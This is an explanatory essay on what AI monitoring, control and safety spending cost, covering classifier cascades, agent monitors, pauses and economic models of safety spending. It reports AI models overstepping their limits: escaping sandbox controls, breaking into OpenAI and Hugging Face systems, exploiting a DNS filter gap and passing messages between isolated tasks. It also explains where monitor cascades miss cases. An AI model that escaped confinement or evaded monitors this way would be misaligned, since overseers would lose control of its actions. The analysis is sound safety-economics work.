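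*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic calculates such overheads. Researchers sampled 1,000 real exchanges from the Claude chatbot and measured their average length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They then calculated how many tokens each classifier would read and write for an exchange of that length. A classifier that only gives a score writes almost nothing, while one that reasons in words first writes much more. The overhead is a percentage of the cost of answering ordinary users. It excludes the cost of training the classifiers and paying the people who design and test them.

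An overhead of this size is typical when a small model guards a larger one. Anthropic estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent. Anthropic also found that reusing calculations the larger model already does takes less computing. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a small detector called a probe can read the model's internal activity along the way. The best method added only one layer's worth of computing, which would be 1.25 percent in a model with 80 equal layers.

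*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's second version, which combines the two approaches. A probe scores every exchange. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange also goes to a separate classifier, and the system averages the two results. In the researchers' tests, the combined system was harder to fool than the separate classifier alone and used a hundredth as much computing power.

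The saving comes from how rarely the second check runs. If the cheap check costs *c₁* and the expensive one *c₂*, both as percentages of the cost of running the main model, and the cheap check passes on a fraction *f* of the traffic, then

overhead = c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the probe adds 0.1 percent overhead, the classifier adds 25 percent when run on every exchange, and the probe passes on only 3 percent of exchanges to the classifier. The total overhead is then 0.1 + (0.03 × 25) = 0.85 percent, instead of 25 percent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 program for finding objects in pictures, which rejected most candidates with a step that needed little computation and saved the more demanding steps for the unclear ones.

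OwnYourAI, a vendor of AI services, lists the relative computing cost of four of Anthropic's systems. The table's last column converts these figures to overheads, assuming that the earliest system is the one that added 23.7 percent.

| System | Relative computing cost | Implied overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 23.7% |
| Single classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 36% |
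| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The final figure is close to Anthropic's own estimate, which *Exstill* gives as roughly 1 percent of computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The fall from 23.7 percent to 1 percent is only a rough measure of progress because the two estimates come from different models and different traffic, but the drop is too large for those differences to explain most of it. Computing use also rose before it fell. Reading whole exchanges made the system harder to fool but increased the computing it needed by half, and the cascade then reduced it.

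As protection got cheaper, the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses fell by 73 percent between the first and last systems in OwnYourAI's table. Wrongful refusals, which inconvenience users but take no computing, also became rarer. The first version made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 percent of user traffic. The newer one refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

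### Why watching agents costs more

This kind of classifier evaluates one exchange at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps over several hours, each harmless on its own, so its monitor has to evaluate the whole sequence to infer what the agent was trying to do.

In March 2026, OpenAI described an early system for monitoring AI agents with another AI model. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, reviewed tens of millions of interactions by coding agents inside the company and flagged actions that went against the user's intent or broke company rules. Human review would have been too expensive. At one minute each, ten million reviews would take 80 people working full time for a year.

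In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing needed for a newer monitoring system at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models being watched. Probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and everything that led up to them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates further, a final automated investigation and a human response.

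OpenAI also starts with a check that uses little computing, yet its overhead is about twenty times Anthropic's. The formula shows how this can happen. A cascade's overhead is low only if it seldom gets past the first stage. Suppose an investigation uses twice as much computing as the work it examines, and a tenth of the work needs one. The overhead is then 20 percent, even if the probes use no computing. These numbers are made up, but a long investigation can easily use more computing than the action that prompted it.

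The 20 percent is also a share of the computing that monitored work uses, and OpenAI notes that it varies a lot between kinds of training and testing. If monitored work used 40 percent of the company's computing, monitoring would add 8 percent to the total.

That coverage has been growing. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored its staff's use of its strongest models and its most advanced training runs. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. When it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. *Exstill* adds that OpenAI later did the same for customers' use of Astra, which again took significant computing power.

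Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences suggest opposite trends in monitoring overhead. Engineers made a fixed monitoring task much cheaper within about a year, while more capable models created new monitoring tasks. Whether overhead rises or falls in the long run depends on which happens faster, and two years of evidence from two companies is not enough to tell.

OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The money comes out of its own margin. If running models took half a company's revenue and it monitored all of them, a 20 percent overhead would cost it 10 percent of revenue. A rival that monitored less could charge lower prices, so competition may push overheads below what safety requires.

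### What people's time adds

People handle the last step of monitoring. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. Fortune (2026) reports that if they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

The cost of reviewing alerts depends almost entirely on how many there are. If three people each spend half an hour on every alert, 100 alerts a day take 150 hours of work, enough to occupy 19 people. With ten times as many agents and the same rate of false alarms, the work would require about 190 people, as in the policing pattern. Better monitors could prevent that increase by raising fewer false alarms, but when real violations are rare, nearly all alerts are false. If one action in a million is a violation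 and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, there are about 100 false alarms for every real violation.

Most human checking of AI happens elsewhere, in offices where people read what an AI system has written before they use it. Its total cost is uncertain because it blends into other work. A lawyer who rewrites a clause while reading an AI draft is reviewing and writing at once. Some simple arithmetic gives the scale. If a tenth of all workers spent one hour of a 40-hour week reviewing AI output, at average pay and with wages at 60 percent of GDP, the cost would be

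0.1 × (1/40) × 60% = 0.15% of GDP

That is more than the United States would spend on computing for monitors if every AI system in the country had OpenAI's overhead. If a fifth of workers each spent two hours a week, it would be 0.6 percent.

Much of this reviewing is ordinary quality control, not control spending in the narrow sense. Review time can also rise while work gets faster overall. If a programmer saves five hours of writing code and spends one hour checking it, the net saving is four hours, but the hour of checking still counts toward the control share.

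### What pauses and restrictions cost

OpenAI's heavier spending followed a break-in by its own models. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI responded by halting much of its research computing and letting each kind of work resume only once it was secure. It also shifted resources toward safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to the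 news site Forkast.

A month later, OpenAI had to stop again. On September 20, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

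OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers this episode and the resulting rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a detailed account. The monitors detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. The wider pause lasted until October 1.

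Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year, although they covered different work. Their cost is lost output rather than spending on control, and estimating it requires assumptions. One part of that cost is idle equipment. If a company had $10 billion of chips that lost their value over five years, idling them all for 25 days would waste about $137 million. The actual waste would be smaller, since chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers or run safety experiments.

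Delay is likely to cost more. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, releasing it 25 days late would cost the company about $820 million in sales. The loss to the economy would be different, because customers would keep using the older model and lose only the improvement. If the company paused alone, some customers would switch to its rivals, who would gain part of what it lost. If all the companies paused together, less business would move between them, but customers everywhere would wait longer for better models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

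The restrictions that remained after the pauses have continuing costs. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a connection to the internet, so it has to build and update an offline substitute for anything the models need to practice on. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine the programs inside them), found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Finding such holes takes a lot of computing, and each new model may find more of them, so this cost, like defense spending, depends on how capable the adversary is.

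OpenAI also built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping quickly matters more as agents work in larger teams. If 10,000 agents ran for two and a half hours after someone noticed a problem, they would do 25,000 agent-hours of work, compared with fewer than 100 if they were stopped within 35 seconds.

The company reviews a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before its public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Reviews like these are mostly a fixed cost for each model. A review that took 20 people two months, at $300,000 per person per year, would cost $1 million, or 0.01 percent of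 sales for a model that earns $10 billion. Delaying the model's use during the review would probably cost the company far more than paying the reviewers.

### The price of an attack and of a defense

The agents that OpenAI is trying to contain are also getting better at breaking into other people's networks. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

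The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and that the fastest run cost about $50. Employing even one expert at $200,000 a year for five months would cost about $83,000, about 500 times the median cost of breaking in.

That ratio overstates the attacker's advantage. The experts were building a whole company network, most of which has nothing to do with keeping intruders out. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, while a real company might notice an intruder and lock it out. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a real attacker would have to obtain a model without working ones. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than planned.

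The price of a break-in matters mainly because it determines which targets are worth attacking. If a break-in takes $50,000 worth of skilled labor and always succeeds, a thief who cares only about money won't attack a network with less than $50,000 worth of things to steal. At $168, almost every business becomes a target. Many small companies that could rely on having little worth stealing would then have to pay for serious protection. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

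Defenders can buy the same attacks to test themselves. A company that paid $168 every week to have an AI system try to break in would spend about $8,700 a year. A million companies doing this would spend $8.7 billion, or less than 0.01 percent of world GDP. The cost of fixing the flaws these tests find is harder to reduce, because someone has to repair the software without breaking whatever depends on it. Repair also appears to be slower than testing, given the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software.

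OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and hopes this will let protection keep up with capability. Protection may not keep up if attackers use equally good models.

### Keeping costly safeguards for dangerous tasks

Most of what people ask AI systems to do is harmless, so companies could reserve their expensive safeguards for the few tasks that aren't. OpenAI already does this to some extent. When it tightened security in August, it applied the strictest requirements to work involving Astra and to anything related to hacking. Customers who want help with cyber defense or biology can get more capable versions through vetting programs.

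To see how much screening can save, and when it stops being a good idea, suppose an AI company handles a million tasks, 1,000 of them dangerous. A thorough safeguard costs $10 per task and always works. A screen costs one cent per task, catches 95 percent of the dangerous tasks, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones.

| | Safeguard everything | Safeguard flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that get the full safeguard | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |
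| Cost of safeguards and screening | $10 million | $219,300 |
| Dangerous tasks that get through | 0 | 50 |

Screening first saves almost $9.8 million but lets 50 dangerous tasks through. It costs the same as safeguarding everything when each of those tasks does about $196,000 of harm. At $10,000 per task, the harm totals $500,000 and screening is clearly better. At $1 million per task, it totals $50 million and the company should have safeguarded everything. Selective safeguards therefore work well against frequent, moderate harms but badly against the catastrophes people worry about most, unless the screen is extremely good.

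OpenAI's incidents suggest that it is hard to know in advance which work is dangerous. Before August, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The July break-in happened during an evaluation and was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In an explanation of the September incident quoted by IANS, OpenAI said it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet.

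After each incident, the company widened its coverage. According to 日本時事新聞, it now monitors all use of its most advanced models in research and all use by its employees. This is evidence against monitoring only selected projects, at least for the most capable systems. Selecting what to investigate within a project has worked better so far. Probes check all activity, even in projects classified as safe, and only the expensive investigations are selective.

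Even so, the second check can't catch dangerous cases that the first one misses. If a probe catches 90 percent of dangerous cases and the investigator catches 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent overall. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more but also send more harmless work to the investigator. In the earlier example, where the classifier adds 25 percent overhead to each exchange it checks, passing on 20 percent of exchanges instead of 3 percent would raise total overhead from 0.85 to 5.1 percent.

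People who want to misuse a model can also split a dangerous task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI tries to catch this after the fact, using AI agents and human investigators who can compare activity across accounts. This works only when the harm unfolds slowly enough for someone to step in.

### A rough total

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing was $219 billion in 2025, which lets us convert these overheads into a share of GDP. At the low end, if monitoring adds 1 percent to the cost of running models and nothing to the cost of training them, and running and training each account for half of the spending, monitoring costs about $1.1 billion. At the high end, if all AI computing carries OpenAI's 20 percent overhead, monitoring makes up a sixth of the total (20/120), or $36.5 billion.

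The other entries in the table rest on weaker assumptions. The low figure for human review is based on 5 percent of workers spending an hour a week on it, and counts only the fifth of that time attributed to distrust of the system's aims. The high figure is based on 20 percent of workers spending an hour a week, and counts all of that time. The estimates for AI companies' own safety and security staff range from 2,000 to 20,000 people, at $500,000 each including overheads. The estimates for ordinary computer security are based on the United States spending the world average of 0.18 percent of GDP on it, with between 1 and 20 percent of that spending protecting AI systems.

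| Cost | Low estimate, share of US GDP | High estimate, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for monitoring | 0.004% | 0.12% |
| People reviewing AI output | 0.015% | 0.30% |
| Safety and security staff at AI companies | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Computer security for AI systems | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Total | 0.02% | 0.5% |

The range in dollars is about $7 billion to $150 billion, or 3 to 67 percent of spending on AI computing. The 67 percent figure is misleading because most of the money at the high end would pay reviewers in other industries. Computing for monitoring alone would be 0.5 to 17 percent of AI computing.

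Human review is the largest cost in both columns, so a good survey of how long people spend on it would narrow the range more than any further detail on classifiers. The total also reflects what companies choose to spend, and OpenAI's two escapes in three months suggest that OpenAI, at least, was spending too little.

These shares may already be out of date, because spending on AI rose by 142 percent in 2025. Another rise of that size would bring spending on AI computing to about $530 billion in 2026, or 1.8 percent of GDP. With the same overheads, computing for monitoring would then cost between 0.01 and 0.3 percent of GDP. The high end of that range would be about the same as the high estimate for human review.

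## How much output it would be worth spending

Today's spending on AI control may be too low, but judging that requires an estimate of what control is worth. Economists often measure the value of safety by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to reduce a risk. The economist Charles Jones applied this method to the risk that AI kills everyone and found that spending several percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile.

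As with the flood wall, this value only sets an upper limit on spending. Suppose people would give up to 5 percent of GDP to remove a risk. If a safeguard that removes it costs 0.1 percent, the best control share is 0.1 percent. If the only safeguard costs 8 percent, the best share is zero, and they should accept the risk and look for a cheaper safeguard.

### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

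Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American government agencies typically use as the value of a life when they assess safety rules. This figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At the same rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending reduces the risk.

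During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper, Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

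### How the model works

Jones then models a society that spends a share *s* of GDP on safety every year until the danger arrives, which takes ten years in the main case. Some of the risk can't be removed at any price, and each extra dollar removes less of the rest:

remaining risk = r × (1 − φ) + r × φ × exp(−a × s)

Here *r* is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and *a* measures how well the spending works. Jones calculates *a* from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending a whole year's GDP on safety. Over ten years, *a* is −10 × ln(1 − ξ).

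Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, this happens when

exp(a × s) = a × φ × r × 122 × (1 − s)²

The number 122 is the value of a life in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption, which is $56,000 a year. Jones reduces this to about 122 because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, and because the model gives later years slightly less weight. The last term accounts for each dollar mattering more to people as they have fewer left to consume.

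In the baseline, *r* is 1 percent and both φ and ξ are one half, so *a* is 6.9. With no spending yet, the right side of the equation is about 4.2, which means the first dollar buys $4.20 worth of safety. The returns then fall until *s* reaches 15.8 percent of GDP. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best yearly share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
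| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Better safety methods can raise or lower the share of output worth spending. The share roughly doubles when ξ rises from 20 to 50 percent, because more of the spending is worthwhile. It then falls as ξ rises to 80 percent, because society needs less money to remove most of the risk it can remove.

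Changing two assumptions together can make a larger difference. If the risk is 2 percent but a year's GDP would eliminate only 20 percent of the removable part, the first dollar buys $2.72 worth of safety, and the best share of GDP to spend is about 22 percent. If the risk is 0.5 percent and spending is equally ineffective, the first dollar buys 68 cents' worth, and the best share is zero.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the fraction of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of simulations and zero in 33.1 percent, mostly where a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent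 of GDP, and the proportion of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

### A problem with the units

These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, society spends 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption, so society pays roughly four times what it gains.

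The cause appears to be that the formula includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost divides the right side of the equation by ten. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety instead of $4.20, so the best share of output to spend in the baseline is zero.

With this correction, the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Spending 1 percent of GDP becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.6 percent. The simulations appear to use the same formula. If it were corrected, the best share would be zero in most simulations with risks of up to 2 percent.

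Jones's broader conclusion may still hold, because many researchers put the risk well above 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the model covers only risk over the next decade, and the survey questions weren't limited to that period. The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore depends on the size of the risk much more than the published results suggest.

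### Whether a richer society should spend a larger share

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider how safety spending should change over centuries. In their model, technology raises both what a society can consume and its yearly chance of destroying itself. The society can lower that chance by giving up some consumption, either to pay for safety or because it bans profitable but dangerous technologies. The chance of catastrophe in a given year is

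constant × A^α × x^β

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the fraction of possible consumption that the society keeps. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the risk, but keeping only half of possible consumption cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and put the whole gain into safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

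In this model, a poor society gives up no consumption for safety, because its people badly need that consumption and their future is worth less to them. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more. Eventually they start to make sacrifices and the risk begins to fall, which happens around 2049 in a simulation that starts in 1949. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that it is unrealistic for a society to do nothing about safety until the risk peaks, and show that a small change to the model would make it start earlier.

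From then on, the share that goes to safety keeps rising. In the long run of the simulation, possible consumption grows by 2 percent a year and actual consumption by 0.8 percent. Suppose a society could consume 100 and gives up half of it for safety. Once it could consume 1,000, it would consume about 126 and give up 874, or 87 percent. The sacrifice would have an output elasticity of about 1.2, yet people would consume two and a half times as much as before. This sacrifice is broader than control spending because it includes the income lost to bans.

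The result holds only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. If it falls too slowly, the society never makes large enough sacrifices, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Faster growth can reduce the total risk because a society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose a stage of development lasts 100 years and carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe every year. The total risk is about 39 percent. If growth is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 22 percent. Faster growth also makes the society rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the simulation, jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

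This argument doesn't work if the danger comes from introducing new technologies instead of living with them. If each invention carries a fixed, one-time risk, reaching it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Speed can even increase the total risk if introducing many inventions at once is especially dangerous. The argument also concerns growth in technology generally, so it doesn't support speeding up AI while defenses against its misuse lag behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

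The timing is different in Gan's 2026 model, which covers a single AI lab over about 18 months. The lab should do more safety work early, relative to the computing power it gives customers, because safety knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers. Danger ends in this model when the lab reaches its most capable system, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model society faces some danger forever. A society might therefore need a burst of safety spending while AI is advancing quickly, even if the best share rises over the following centuries.

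### What safety might cost instead

In Gan's model, safety can also cost far less than it is worth. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and the freed computing power goes to safety research. The chance of losing control of AI falls from 25 to 14 percent in one scenario and from 75 to 51 percent in another. If the services were worth $200 billion a year, customers would lose about $35 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of a year's American GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, the 11-percentage-point reduction in the first scenario would be worth $1.1 million to every person. Gan built these scenarios from judgments about the risk and how well safety research works, so they are not evidence that safety is this cheap.

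The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated the cost of a much more drastic form of control, watching everyone all the time. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers this as one way to protect civilization from a possible future technology that would otherwise almost certainly devastate it, for example by making it easy for anyone with basic training in biology to kill millions. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a mailing-list post, describes the "freedom tag" Bostrom imagines, which everybody would wear and which would transmit encrypted video and sound to detect signs of a planned attack. At $140 each, tags for everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

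At $140 each, tags for 8 billion people would cost $1.1 trillion, just under 1 percent of current world output. The yearly cost would be about 0.2 percent of output if each tag lasted five years, but would stay near 1 percent if the $140 had to cover a new tag or a service fee every year.

Beyond the price of the tags, such a system would need people to review the alerts and police to respond to them. Employing one full-time watcher for every 100 people, each paid the average output per person, would add another 1 percent of GDP. The larger harms, which may never appear in a budget, include the loss of privacy, the arrest of innocent people, and the danger that a government would use the system to crush its opponents. Because the tags would monitor people rather than AI systems, they could deter someone from misusing AI but wouldn't reveal what an AI system was doing inside a data center.

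### Disputed risks and unknown returns

All estimates of what safety is worth depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions the survey of AI researchers because people tend to misjudge small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is worded. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association for AI research, who objected that many of the survey's questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

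In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would justify large economic sacrifices. The corrected formula weakens this argument, because at 1 percent the baseline no longer justifies any spending.

Growiec and Prettner get a much larger number from a lower risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they find that people should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even on the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Their number is larger partly because it is for avoiding the risk altogether, while Jones asks how much to spend on methods that remove only some of it. Their baseline also assumes that AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, which makes the future far more valuable.

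Disagreement about the risk can be a reason to spend more. Lashkari suggests that a society might plan for the highest plausible probability instead of the average. Suppose experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, with an average of 2 percent. In the corrected model, with the other assumptions at their baseline values, a planner would spend nothing if they used the average and 15.8 percent of GDP if they used the highest estimate. But this approach can justify enormous sacrifices based on a few pessimistic estimates unless someone limits which estimates count as plausible.

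The return on spending is even less certain than the risk. Jones has no data on how much each dollar would reduce the risk, so tries nearly every possible value. Lashkari adds that it isn't clear what the money would pay for, since most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper ("ooms" are orders of magnitude), worries that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. People who work on AI safety already accuse one another of making the problem worse.

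Uncertain returns are a reason to begin with experiments. Suppose a $300 billion program has an even chance of producing $900 billion of benefits and an even chance of producing nothing. Starting it immediately would produce an average net gain of $150 billion. If a $10 billion trial could first show whether the program would work, the average net gain would rise to $290 billion, because society would cancel the program if the trial failed. The best first step may therefore cost a small fraction of what the whole program would be worth.

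### How much future people count

Jones's main results count only people alive today. Adding a modest concern for one future generation triples the value of survival, which raises the baseline share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. In the corrected formula, the same tripling would lower the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from about 2.4 to 0.8 percent.

Giving full weight to everyone who might ever live would raise the value of survival so much that almost any sacrifice could seem justified. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on reasoning that would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, so governments don't need that reasoning.

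Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the death of everyone as the sum of many individual deaths, but Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people may not value it that way. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh argued in a May 2026 speech that extinction differs from other economic losses because nobody is left to recover from it. Clark, in *Import AI 459*, reports Leigh as saying that a society that "doubles GDP and doubles its extinction risk" has made a worse bargain than its economic statistics suggest. Leigh proposed treating safeguards as a kind of capital that countries invest in, but Clark's account of the speech gives no price for the risk.

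### Why actual spending stays lower

Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety research at close to zero percent of world GDP, and even the high estimate for all American control spending in 2025 is about 0.5 percent. Spending 1 percent of American GDP would take more than $310 billion a year. Whether the gap is a mistake depends on the size of the risk and how much the spending would reduce it, but there are reasons to expect too little spending even if everyone agreed on both.

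Chevalier uses asteroid defense to test what governments actually pay to avoid extinction. In 2022, NASA showed that it could knock a harmless asteroid off course. Chevalier generously puts the cost of American asteroid defense at $3 billion, and guesses that it reduced the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by about 1 in 83,000. For 340 million people, that means around 4,000 lives saved on average, at about $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million. In a 2023 poll, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do this work, so a lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending.

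A likelier explanation is that each country pays the whole cost of its asteroid defense and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety program costs $100 billion and would be worth $30 billion to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $200 billion after costs, but none would pay for the program alone. Staying home during the pandemic was different because it also protected the person who did it. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because a country that holds back its own AI companies may only help another country's companies get ahead.

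AI companies face the same problem, which Jones describes as a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be safer if they slowed down together. Each lab may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore lead. In a forum discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant argues against an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model that countries that fear conquest will keep building dangerous technology however rich they become, so wealth alone may not increase spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results assume good policy, and that bad enough policy could reverse them.

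Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research, which could close part of the gap. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the United States spent $219 billion on AI computing in 2025, so raising the full $310 billion from it would have required a tax of more than 140 percent, even if companies had kept buying just as much. A 10 percent tax would have raised about $22 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP. It would also have raised the price of computing for the companies' own safety work unless the law exempted it.

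Countries sometimes pay for protection that also benefits others. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change, which benefits the whole world. That spending took decades of evidence and political argument to achieve, while Jones's model allows only ten years for AI.
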